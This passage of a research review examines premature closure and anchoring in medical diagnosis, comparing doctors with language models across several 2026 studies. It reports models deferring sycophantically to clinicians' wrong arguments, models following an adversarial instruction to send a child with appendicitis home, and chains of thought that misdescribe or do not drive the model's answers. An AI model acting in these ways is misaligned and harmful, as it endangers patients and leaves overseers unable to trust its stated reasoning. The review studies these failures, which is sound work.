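None of these experiments measured closure itself. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* by timing how long 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates spent on each part of a case. A distracting detail that suggested the wrong disease appeared at the start of the case, at the end, or not at all. For example, one patient with cirrhosis had had surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, which led some students to diagnose a recurrence of the cancer.

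| Distracting detail | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Share of answers matching the distraction | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the start | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

An early distraction made students less accurate and about 11% faster, as one would expect if they accepted the wrong diagnosis and paid less attention to the rest of the case. Weighing two competing diagnoses should have slowed them down. Al Essa and colleagues therefore regard premature closure as the result of a misleading clue and the confidence it produces, not as a separate bias.

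The researchers acknowledge that the faster reading has other explanations. The students may have kept reading but looked only for support for their first idea. The instructions to work quickly, and the assurance that first impressions are often correct, probably also encouraged them to settle early. A distraction at the end produced almost as many of the matching errors without significantly changing reading time, so doctors can make the same mistake after reading everything at normal speed.

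Reading time can at best show that someone has settled on a diagnosis, not that doing so was premature, because a student who recognized the right disease early might also read the rest more quickly.

Staal and colleagues used an eye-tracker to see which facts doctors looked at. Nineteen residents diagnosed 12 written cases, each with a diagnosis supposedly suggested by a colleague. The suggestion was right in half the cases. Residents were correct 57% of the time after a right suggestion and 20% after a wrong one.

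If selective attention caused the errors, residents who gave wrong answers should have looked less at the evidence for the right diagnosis and more at the evidence for the wrong one. The researchers measured how long residents spent on each:

| Suggestion | Final diagnosis | Seconds on evidence for the right diagnosis | Seconds on evidence for the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4.0 | 3.2 |
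| Right | Wrong | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Residents who accepted a wrong suggestion, or replaced it with another wrong answer, looked at the evidence for the right diagnosis for about as long as residents who accepted a correct suggestion. Only residents who rejected a wrong suggestion and found the right answer looked at that evidence for longer. Confidence did not distinguish the four groups, averaging between 64% and 67% in each.

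The extra looking may have helped these residents find the answer, or they may have known which facts mattered and looked at them for that reason. Staal and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. Only 22 answers fell into this group, so the result needs repeating. The residents also saw all the information at once and couldn't ask for more, so the experiment did not test the kind of closure in which a doctor never asks the important question.

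### A standard that does not depend on the outcome

In an editorial on the 2010 experiment, Stephen Pauker and John Wong wrote that it did not settle how to tell when a useful mental shortcut becomes a harmful bias. Thirty years earlier, Pauker and Kassirer had published part of an answer in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In their method, a doctor compares the probability that a patient has a disease with the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile, then considers whether a test result could move the patient's probability across that threshold.

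Treating someone who has the disease brings a benefit, B, and treating someone who doesn't have it does harm, H. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The point at which they are equal is:

treatment threshold = H ÷ (B + H)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Now suppose there is a test with a likelihood ratio of 8 for a positive result and 0.1 for a negative one. Ignoring the cost and risk of the test itself, Bayes' theorem gives these results:

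| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.05% | Stop and do not treat |
| 8% | 41% | 0.9% | Test |
| 30% | 77% | 4% | Test |
| 60% | 92% | 13% | Treat without testing |

If the probability of disease is 8%, a doctor who stopped would leave the patient untreated, because 8% is below the 10% threshold for treatment. But a positive test result would raise the probability to 41% and make treatment worthwhile, so stopping is premature. At 0.5%, stopping is justified, because even a positive result would raise the probability to only about 4% and the doctor would not treat the patient either way. With these numbers, the test is useful between about 1.4% and 53%. Above that range, she should treat without testing, because even a negative result would leave the probability over 10%.

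These verdicts do not depend on what the patient turns out to have. Of every 200 patients at 0.5%, one has the disease, and a doctor who stops will miss it. A reviewer who saw only that patient might call it premature closure, although the doctor made the right decision given the findings. At 8%, 92 out of 100 patients do not have the disease. A doctor who stops will usually be right about the diagnosis, and nobody will review her decision, but she should still have ordered the test.

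Real tests take time and can cause harm, so Pauker and Kassirer include the risk of the test in their thresholds, which narrows the range of probabilities in which testing is worthwhile. These drawbacks also matter when more than one test is available. Two positive results from equally good, independent tests would raise a probability of 0.5% to about 24%, well above the treatment threshold. If both tests were free and harmless, stopping at 0.5% would no longer be justified. But about 118 of every 1,000 such patients would test positive on the first test, and the doctor would have to investigate all of them, even though fewer than five would have the disease.

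The method depends on an accurate probability. A doctor who has never heard of a disease cannot estimate its probability, and one who is too confident may put it at 0.5% when the findings support 8%, then correctly calculate from that figure that she can stop. A reviewer therefore has to use the probability that the available findings supported, even if the doctor believed otherwise. Hindsight can distort the reviewer's estimate too, unless the reviewer works from the record as it stood when the doctor stopped and does not know the outcome.

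In the chest-pain example, asking the man how his pain began would have taken a few seconds, and his answer could have changed the treatment. By this standard, the resident stopped too early, and that would be true even if the man had turned out to have an ordinary heart attack.

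## Do models settle on a diagnosis too early?

Researchers now look for premature closure in language models too, but they use the term for several different behaviors. A model might choose an answer when none of the options is right, name one disease when several are still plausible, or stop asking for information while an important fact is missing.

In the chest-pain case, a model could pick "heart attack" from a list of options that leaves out aortic dissection. It could list only a heart attack in its differential diagnosis. Or it could diagnose the man without asking how his pain began, which was the resident's mistake. A model could do one of these things without doing the others. All three differ from early commitment, which concerns the model's internal state while it writes a chain of thought. The studies below look at what models answer and what information they ask for.

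### Answering when no option is right

Handler and colleagues gave five models 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a similar set from African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half of the questions in each set, and their instructions allowed the models to decline to answer. They also used 861 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with scoring criteria written by physicians, and 191 adversarial queries that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers.

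The researchers ran every test twice, the second time with an added safety prompt. For the exam questions, this prompt told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table shows how often each model gave an answer that the researchers counted as premature closure, without and then with the prompt.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
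|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, right option removed | 81% → 65% | 78% → 53% | 75% → 29% | 64% → 42% | 55% → 48% |
| AfriMed-QA, right option removed | 82% → 66% | 74% → 48% | 73% → 34% | 68% → 47% | 53% → 45% |
| HealthBench | 25% → 19% | 45% → 38% | 24% → 16% | 21% → 16% | 34% → 28% |
| Adversarial queries | 59% → 51% | 91% → 82% | 90% → 76% | 74% → 54% | 77% → 62% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on both exams and best on the adversarial queries, which suggests that the tests do not measure a single trait. Without the safety prompt, the five models rank in the same order on both exams, but that order is almost unrelated to their ranking on the adversarial queries. The evidence for separate traits comes mostly from Claude, however, because the other four models rank in nearly the same order on both kinds of test.

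A better reason to separate them is that an adversarial query can make a model fail even when its diagnosis is right. One query described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with this plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. In those cases the model followed a dangerous instruction, which is a serious fault but a different one from settling on the wrong disease.

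Another objection to the exam results is that the format invites an answer. A typical question asks which option is most likely, and one of them is still the most likely after the best one is removed. When a question is about treatment, the second-best option may even be acceptable. The case also usually contains enough information for a diagnosis, so a model that picks a wrong option has failed to point out that the right answer is missing, rather than stopped before it had enough evidence. Handler and colleagues did not test doctors, who might also choose the closest option.

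The permission to abstain weakens this objection, but the effect of the safety prompt partly supports it. With the prompt, the average rate of wrongly choosing an option fell from about 70% to 48% on both exams. Because a short instruction made that much difference, some of the original answers probably reflected how the models understood the task, rather than an inability to see that no option fitted. Four of the models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3 improved the most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the intact ones. Even when explicitly told to abstain if in doubt, the models still wrongly chose an option nearly half the time.

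The HealthBench conversations are closer to ordinary use. Physicians labeled 181 of them as lacking necessary detail but not urgent, such as a message from someone whose hands kept trembling for no clear reason. The models answered 73% to 96% of these without a clarifying question. The rate of premature closure was 5% to 36% on 180 other conversations that lacked detail but might be urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that models detect signs of danger better than missing information.

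That may be true, but the two rates measure different things. Models failed the non-urgent conversations by answering without asking for more information, and the urgent ones by giving advice without directing the person to appropriate care. A model that told everyone with chest pain to call an ambulance would pass the urgent test without asking any questions. The standard prompt's request for a "clear, direct" response may also have discouraged questions.

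GPT-5.4 judged all the models' answers on the open-ended tests, including its own, and had the lowest rate of premature closure on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the answers and agreed with GPT-5.4 fairly well, so favoritism is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though it could affect close comparisons.

### Naming one disease when several are possible

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes revealed in stages. Each model first gave a differential diagnosis, then chose tests, named the final diagnosis and planned treatment. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when it had all the information. Failure rates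 on differential diagnosis were often above 80%.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, while clinicians preserve uncertainty and refine their differentials. That would be a clear case of premature closure, but the way the study scored differentials makes it hard to tell whether the models did this.

The questions asked the model to select every option that applied. A response succeeded only if it included all the correct options and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all eight right is:

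0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

This model would fail 83% of the questions even though it was right about most of the diseases. A model that judged each option correctly 90% of the time would still fail 57%. A final diagnosis usually has one right answer, so scoring it doesn't require several correct judgments at once.

The study's accuracy scores also suggest that something like this happened. Across all questions, the models averaged between 81% and 90%. In a regression, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses. Judged by failure rates, the gap would be 70 points or more, so the models presumably got a good part of each list right.

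The failure rate also does not separate lists that were too short from lists that were too long. A model that narrowed its search too soon and named only a heart attack would fail the chest-pain question, but so would one that searched widely enough to name every correct disease and also added pneumonia.

The final diagnoses are some evidence against the claim. The models could see their earlier answers as each case went on. If they had fixed on a wrong disease at the first stage, many should have kept it to the end, yet nearly all the final diagnoses were right. The later findings may have made the right diagnosis obvious, so this doesn't rule out a weaker tendency to narrow the list too early. The study had no physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether doctors would have kept more possibilities open. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, so the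 results don't show how the same models would do when they reason at length.

### Models and doctors in the emergency room

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared a model with doctors. They took the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department as they stood at three points: triage, the emergency physician's evaluation, and admission to the hospital. At each point, OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians read the same text and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess the source, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

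A list counted as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. These are the published figures, which differ slightly from those in the preprint:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. Its lead was largest at this stage, when the least information was available. This can fit with the conclusion that models are weakest at the start of a case, because o1 and the doctors were all less accurate at triage than later on. The two studies also scored lists of diagnoses in nearly opposite ways. A list of five diseases with the right one in fourth place counts as correct in the emergency-room experiment, but could easily fail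 under the rules that Rao and colleagues used.

Scoring of this kind can favor whoever writes the longest list. allenlimd makes this criticism of the whole study in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. In the study's tests on published case conferences, where a list could be any length, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first in 66.3% of 101 cases and in its top ten in 81.2%. In a related test, the model proposed more than 30 investigations for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the raters still judged the plan "helpful."

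The criticism is weaker against the emergency-room results, because everyone could list at most five diagnoses. The 67.1% is the share of cases in which o1 listed the right diagnosis in any position, although allenlimd describes it as the share in which o1 ranked that diagnosis first. The limit doesn't completely remove the problem, since a model may list five diseases while a doctor lists only the two or three she suspects.

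A more direct way to test whether a differential is too narrow is to check whether it includes the diseases most dangerous to miss, such as aortic dissection in the chest-pain case. Brodeur and colleagues did this with a separate set of teaching cases. The typical o1-preview list included 92% of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, not significantly more than the lists of attending physicians or residents. With 16 to 18 responses from each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference in either direction, but it gives no sign that the model listed fewer dangerous diagnoses than doctors did.

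In the emergency-room experiment, the researchers supplied the records and chose the three stopping points, so neither o1 nor the doctors had to decide when they had enough information. Gustavo Carneiro, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. The experiment is good evidence that a model can produce a useful list of possible diagnoses from whatever information it receives, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would have looked for more.

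### Stopping before the important test

Researchers have to let the model control what it learns to study that decision. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues wrote 20 difficult blood cancer cases and gave them to 32 models (*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, 2026). Each case had three rounds: an outpatient visit, the first investigations in the hospital, and a final stage with detailed pathology and genetic results. At every turn, the model could request one piece of information or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

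The models made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last. Several asked for just one or two items before committing, without requesting genetic results that help determine the treatment. Of the three behaviors, this is the closest to what doctors call premature closure. It is hard to justify stopping when the model could have requested a result that might change the treatment.

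Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. But this correlation is across different models, and a more capable model may both request more information and give better answers about blood cancer from the same information. A better test would give a model the results it had not requested and see whether its diagnosis or treatment plan improved.

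The share of information a model requests is also an imperfect measure of how well it investigates, because some of the unread results may have been unimportant and an expert might have skipped them too. Examiners made a similar mistake when they gave medical students points for every reasonable question. About 41% of the models' requests produced no information, often because the item was invalid or not yet available, and the program ended a case after too many bad requests. After several refusals, a model may have had little reason to ask again.

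The study also provides better evidence than Rao's about narrow differentials. The 32 models averaged 67% on the main diagnosis and 44% on the differential, which was the weakest part for every model. The scoring compared each model's list with an expert's list of N alternatives and counted only the N best matches. Extra diseases lowered the score only if the list exceeded ten entries or twice N, whichever was larger. A low score therefore usually meant that the model had missed the expert's alternatives or named them imprecisely, not that it had listed a few too many. Braitsch and colleagues caution that the differential is the most subjective part of the test, since good doctors may disagree about which alternatives belong on the list.

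They also report "pronounced diagnostic anchoring," meaning that models stuck to their first diagnosis. Of the cases where a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, 66% were still wrong or only partly right in the third round. However, the standard for a correct diagnosis became stricter with each round. A broad disease name could earn full credit at first, but by the end the answer had to include the genetic subtype and risk category.

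In one case, the models correctly diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, in the first round and correctly changed to acute myeloid leukemia in the third. They revised the diagnosis when the evidence changed, which is the opposite of anchoring. The study still counted 26 of 29 such diagnoses as having deteriorated, because the final answers lacked the complete classification.

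The researchers also looked for bias in the reasoning itself by having Claude Opus 4.6 label the errors in 1,008 chains of thought from 17 of the models. The most common labels were premature closure, anchoring and search satisficing (ending a search after finding one plausible explanation). They call these the dominant failures and compare the models with novice doctors. But the labels appeared in only 8.8% of the chains, far too few to account for an average score of 56%.

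Part of the explanation is that the labels left out incomplete investigation, which the study measured separately. The rest may be that a model can write a sensible argument from the results it has without mentioning the one it didn't request. On a rubric for written clinical reasoning, 91% of the chains reached the threshold for high quality. The paper's abstract says these scores "decorrelated" from accuracy, which overstates the case because the two correlated at 0.56 across the 17 models. Still, many high-scoring chains led to wrong answers.

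### A system built to decide when to stop

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to make the same kind of decision and does much better, though on different cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the system and a benchmark that turns 304 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. The system or doctor being tested decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. Each investigation adds to the cost.

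MAI-DxO runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*), MAI-DxO scored 83%, physicians who could consult textbooks and the internet scored 36%, and physicians who could not scored 22%. On cases drawn from emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Its estimated cost of diagnosis was between a third and a half that of existing systems.

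The system chose when to stop and was right 83% of the time, which makes it hard to argue that language models inevitably stop too soon. Its lower cost also suggests that premature closure can't be fixed simply by asking for more tests. According to 박, MAI-DxO estimates the expected value and cost of each test. This resembles the threshold method that Pauker and Kassirer proposed for doctors.

But high accuracy does not show that every decision to stop testing was justified. A doctor can guess correctly from little evidence, as the audit of iron-deficiency anemia illustrated, and so can a model. To count cases of premature closure, someone would have to review the record at the point where MAI-DxO stopped and judge whether any remaining test could have changed the treatment.

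The comparison with doctors also somewhat favors the system, because specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult, and the physicians in the study were generalists working alone. In the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel contributed a further gain. The best results used GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some of the evidence is also invented, because the Gatekeeper can make up plausible results for tests that the original case did not describe. This keeps a missing result from hinting that the test was irrelevant.

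The blood-cancer models had no panel and no explicit way to weigh the value of a test. They may have stopped early as much because of this setup as because of any fixed property of language models. Running MAI-DxO on the blood-cancer cases, or running the same models with and without the panel, would help settle this.

### Anchoring on a doctor's opinion

In all these tests, the model worked alone. In practice, a doctor often tells the model what she suspects, and a wrong suggestion may mislead it, just as wrong suggestions misled the residents in Staal and colleagues' eye-tracking study.

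Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models, some with several levels of reasoning, for 21 versions in all. Each version diagnosed every case alone and after reading a clinician's differential and proposed next steps. The expert notes included the right diagnosis, which the misleading notes left out. In both conditions, the researchers instructed the model to do its own analysis.

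Expert notes raised the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, while misleading notes lowered it by 5.4 points. Part of the gain came from copying, because the expert notes contained the answer. The loss from misleading notes ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to no measurable loss for Gemini 3 Pro.

This looks like anchoring, but the models could also have been deferring to the user. In anchoring, an early idea has too much influence because it came early, whereas in deference the clinician's idea has too much influence because the clinician holds it. In a strong form of deference, which researchers call sycophancy, a model agrees with the user whether or not the user is right. Either tendency would make misleading notes harmful, but their effects should differ when the model answers first and the clinician then disagrees. A model that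 anchors on its first idea should keep its answer, and a deferential one should give it up.

Lopez and colleagues also ran this test. After the model had chosen a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for either the correct diagnosis or a plausible wrong one.

| Model | Wrong at first, switched after a correct argument | Right at first, switched after a misleading argument |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
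| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The models at the top of the table clearly deferred. GPT-4o gave up nearly every right answer when someone argued against it, so it was not anchored to its own first idea. Its agreement is also almost worthless as a second opinion. In cases it can solve alone, it agrees about 100% of the time with a doctor who is right and 97% of the time with a doctor who argues for a plausible error. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, which by Bayes' theorem should barely change the doctor's confidence.

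The models at the bottom look more like a doctor who has anchored on a diagnosis. GPT-5 with reasoning resisted nearly all the misleading arguments, but it kept more than 70% of its wrong answers when given a sound argument for the right one. Within the GPT-5 family, more reasoning made the model harder to mislead and harder to correct. A single score for "resisting pressure" would reflect only the first of these effects.

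Another experiment varied how confident the clinician sounded. Misleading notes reduced accuracy less when they began with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning." For GPT-5 without reasoning, misleading notes without such a statement had lowered the share of lists with the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and adding the statement closed that gap. The notes still gave the same diseases in the same order, so anchoring on early information would not predict the change. Deference to the clinician explains it better, at least for this model.

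Expert notes still helped when the clinician expressed doubt, so the models weren't simply ignoring her. They may have examined her suggestions more carefully. It is also sensible to give less weight to a colleague who admits she is unsure. Deference is a fault only when the model gives an opinion more weight than the clinician's record and arguments deserve.

In 20 of the 21 versions, a plausible wrong diagnosis persuaded the model more often than an implausible one. But GPT-4o abandoned the right answer 78.5% of the time even when the wrong diagnosis was one no expert would have listed. Giving reasons for the wrong diagnosis made GPT-5 without reasoning more likely to give up a right answer (45.7%, compared with 16.5% for a bare assertion), but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to do so (42.9%, compared with 73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare assertion as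 an authoritative judgment and engage more critically with an argument it can check, though their experiments do not identify the cause.

They call the broader effect "content steering," meaning that a clinician's suggestions appear in the model's answer as though the model had reached them independently. For a doctor who wants a second opinion, the cause matters less than whether the model answers before or after it gets her view. If the model tends to defer, she should get its diagnosis before she reveals her own. If it tends to keep its first answer, arguing afterward will rarely help, even when she is right.

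A cleaner test of anchoring would keep the misleading list the same and change only its position and stated source. Researchers could place it before or after the patient's findings, much as Al Essa and colleagues moved a distracting detail, and attribute it to the user, an old hospital note or the model itself. The model would be anchoring if its diagnosis changed with the list's position, and deferring to the source if its diagnosis changed with the attribution.

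## Can written reasoning be graded as evidence of how an answer was reached?

A doctor who asks a language model for a second opinion gets a diagnosis and written reasons for it. If the reasons showed how the model reached its answer, she could use them to decide how far to trust it. Supervisors in teaching hospitals have a similar problem when they read a trainee's notes. To make supervisors' judgments more consistent, medical educators developed rubrics, scoring guides that break the reasoning in a note into parts. Researchers now apply one of these rubrics to language models.

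### How educators grade a note

IDEA is a rubric, published in 2015, for scoring the notes medical students write when they admit a patient to the hospital. The name stands for its four parts: interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation and alternatives. A later version, Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA), describes what earns each point and gives a total out of 10.

Suppose the resident who mistook the aortic dissection for a heart attack had written up his diagnosis in full:

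| Part | Points | What the writer must do | The resident's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | Condense the case to its key findings | A 61-year-old man with high blood pressure has had severe chest pain for an hour. He is gray and sweating, with an abnormal tracing and raised troponin. |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | List the likely diagnoses and commit to one | Heart attack is most likely, followed by a lung clot and aortic dissection. |
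| Explanation | 0–2 | Say why the first diagnosis fits | The tracing suggests a blocked coronary artery, and the troponin shows injury to the heart muscle. |
| Alternatives | 0–2 | Say why the others fit less well | A lung clot would not usually cause this tracing. Dissection is far rarer, and his chest X-ray is normal. |

This note could earn all 10 points even though the diagnosis is wrong and the resident really chose it because he had just treated two heart attacks.

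The physicians who developed R-IDEA tested it without the patients' full charts, so they could score whether a note showed clinical reasoning but not whether the reasoning was right. They expected a supervisor who knew the patient to judge both.

Researchers measure agreement between raters with a statistic called the intraclass correlation, which in simplified form is:

agreement = variation between notes ÷ total variation in scores

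A value of 1 means that scores differ only because the notes differ. For the original IDEA, Jiang and colleagues give values of 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. The revised version reached 0.84. Some of this improvement may come from the raters, who belonged to the panel that wrote the revision and already shared a view of what a good note looks like. Still, 0.84 is high, and it suggests that careful readers can agree on how well a note sets out its reasoning, even without knowing whether the writer reasoned that way.

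### Do people know why they decided?

According to Jiang and colleagues, rubrics from medical education generally assume that what people write is a meaningful account of their reasoning. The assumption fails if the writer is insincere, like a student who adds alternatives only because the grader wants to see them, or if the writer is sincere but mistaken about their own reasoning.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often make sincere mistakes when explaining their own judgments, because they often cannot observe the causes. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation give whatever reason seems plausible.

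In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave a more favorable account of verbal reports, arguing that people can accurately say what is in their working memory while they do a task. Reports become less reliable when people have to explain why they did something, or describe it long afterward, because they then fill gaps by inference.

By this standard, a doctor who thinks aloud during a case provides better evidence of their reasoning than one who later writes a note to justify a decision. Neither can report much about recognition, because it leaves no steps in working memory.

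Thinking aloud can also interfere with the thinking, so Durning, Dong and colleagues had 22 internists answer 32 exam questions first and describe their thoughts afterward (*Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning*, 2015). The doctors were right about 60% of the time when their descriptions suggested recognition, and 30% to 35% of the time when they described comparing diagnoses.

This seems to favor intuition, provided the descriptions were accurate. The researchers counted an explanation as recognition if the doctor flatly stated that certain findings meant a certain disease. But a doctor who felt sure might speak that way however she had reached the answer, while one who was unsure would mention the alternatives. Doctors who had worked longer hours in the previous days also said more about each question, though their accuracy was not significantly different. The length of an explanation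 can evidently vary for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Language models can also misdescribe their own methods. The researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's diagnosis of preeclampsia also traced how it added 36 and 59, an example recounted in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They found that the model relied partly on a stored shortcut for adding numbers of about that size. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Its answer was plausible in the same way that the shoppers' answers were.

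### A nearly perfect score for writing

Brodeur and colleagues used R-IDEA to compare models with doctors on 20 teaching cases. Two physicians scored the write-ups:

| Writer | Perfect scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 | 59% |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 | 35% |
| Residents | 16 of 72 | 22% |

Despite this large lead in written reasoning, o1-preview was not significantly better than any of the other groups at identifying diagnoses that must not be missed in the same cases.

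The attending physicians' scores may be weak evidence of how they reasoned. Doctors normally write for colleagues, who do not need an explanation of why each alternative is unlikely. In the notes used to develop R-IDEA, residents and more senior trainees averaged only 0.49 of the 2 points for alternatives, or about 25%. When Braitsch and colleagues applied the rubric to models' chains of thought about blood cancer, the models earned 77.5% of those points. The documents and graders differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models readily explain why alternatives are unlikely, while busy doctors leave this out. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, averaged 8.9 out of 10 for its reasoning but only 56.4% for overall accuracy.

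Researchers call a test saturated when nearly every answer gets full marks. A perfect score on such a test carries very little information. Suppose 90% of o1-preview's answers rest on good reasoning, by whatever standard, and all of those earn perfect scores. Since 97.5% of its answers were perfect, three-quarters of the badly reasoned ones must also have earned perfect scores. A perfect score would then raise the probability that an answer was well reasoned only from 90% to about 92%.

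An imperfect score would be much more informative, because in this example it would always mean that something was wrong. A saturated test can therefore still catch an unusual failure, such as an updated model that no longer explains its alternatives. It also shows that the model can reliably write the kind of note that supervisors want from trainees, which is useful if the model's job is to draft notes. But a doctor cannot use the test to decide which of the model's well-written answers to doubt.

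### One edited question

Testing faithfulness requires an experiment. Barez and colleagues propose four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning, the account must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is debatable because a faithful account can describe unsound reasoning, as when the medical student admitted to diagnosing a heart attack because the last patient had one. Researchers can test the other three by changing something and seeing what happens.

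Xu, Gao and colleagues did this with exam questions in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026). One question was which drug doctors give to prevent acute mountain sickness, with acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem as the options. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, wrote that the condition was acute mountain sickness and that acetazolamide treats and prevents altitude sickness. It correctly chose acetazolamide.

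The researchers then changed the word "acute" to "chronic." Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness, which develops in people who live at high altitude for a long time. In its new chain of reasoning, the model wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness," discussed how to treat the acute illness, and chose acetazolamide again.

The second answer may be acceptable, because doctors have also used acetazolamide for the chronic illness. But the argument for it addresses a different question from the one asked. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure because neither the chain nor the answer changed in response to the edit.

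It is less clear that the chain was unfaithful. The model may have treated the question as one about acute mountain sickness, in which case the chain accurately reflected the model's misreading. Finding out would require examining the model's internal activity or running further experiments.

### The same test on thousands of questions

Xu and colleagues made 10,615 edits of this kind in tests of 11 open models. They reversed the severity of an illness, changed "reports" to "does not report," or altered the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the new chain mentioned the change and whether the answer was different:

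| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The researchers emphasize the 72.9% in which nothing responded. They checked for mentions by searching for particular words, which could miss a paraphrase. But when a language model judged the chains by meaning, the figure was almost the same, 74.3%.

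The bigger problem is that most of the edits did not change the right answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. If an edit changes the age of a patient with an obvious fracture from 40 to 75, a good doctor might notice the new age, correctly decide that it doesn't affect the diagnosis, and not mention it. Xu and colleagues would count a model that did the same as a failure. The 72.9% therefore includes both cases where the model ignored the edit and cases where it had no reason to mention it.

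The 16.6% of cases in which the edit changed the answer and the chain did not mention the edit are better evidence of unfaithfulness, although they get less attention. They make up about 85% of all the changed answers. Some of these answers may have changed because small models can switch answers after almost any change in wording, but a reader of those chains would still not have learned what changed the answer.

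Xu and colleagues also damaged the chains by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, changing numbers or inserting irrelevant sentences, and then had each model continue from the damaged version. Across all 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. Nine of the open models also answered the questions without a chain of thought, and the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 percentage points. The chains seem to have contributed little to accuracy on these questions.

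This result may not extend to harder cases. The mountain sickness question requires the model to recall one fact, and a model often has the answer to such a question before it writes any reasoning. The models were also weak by the standards of late 2026. The 11 open ones were small, and the other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The figures in the table exclude those three because the researchers had stored only their answers.

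Xu and colleagues call the chains "decorative," meaning that the chains do not drive the answer. They note that this is a weaker claim than calling the chains unfaithful, which would require them to misdescribe what did drive the answer.

### Deleting the reasons a model cites

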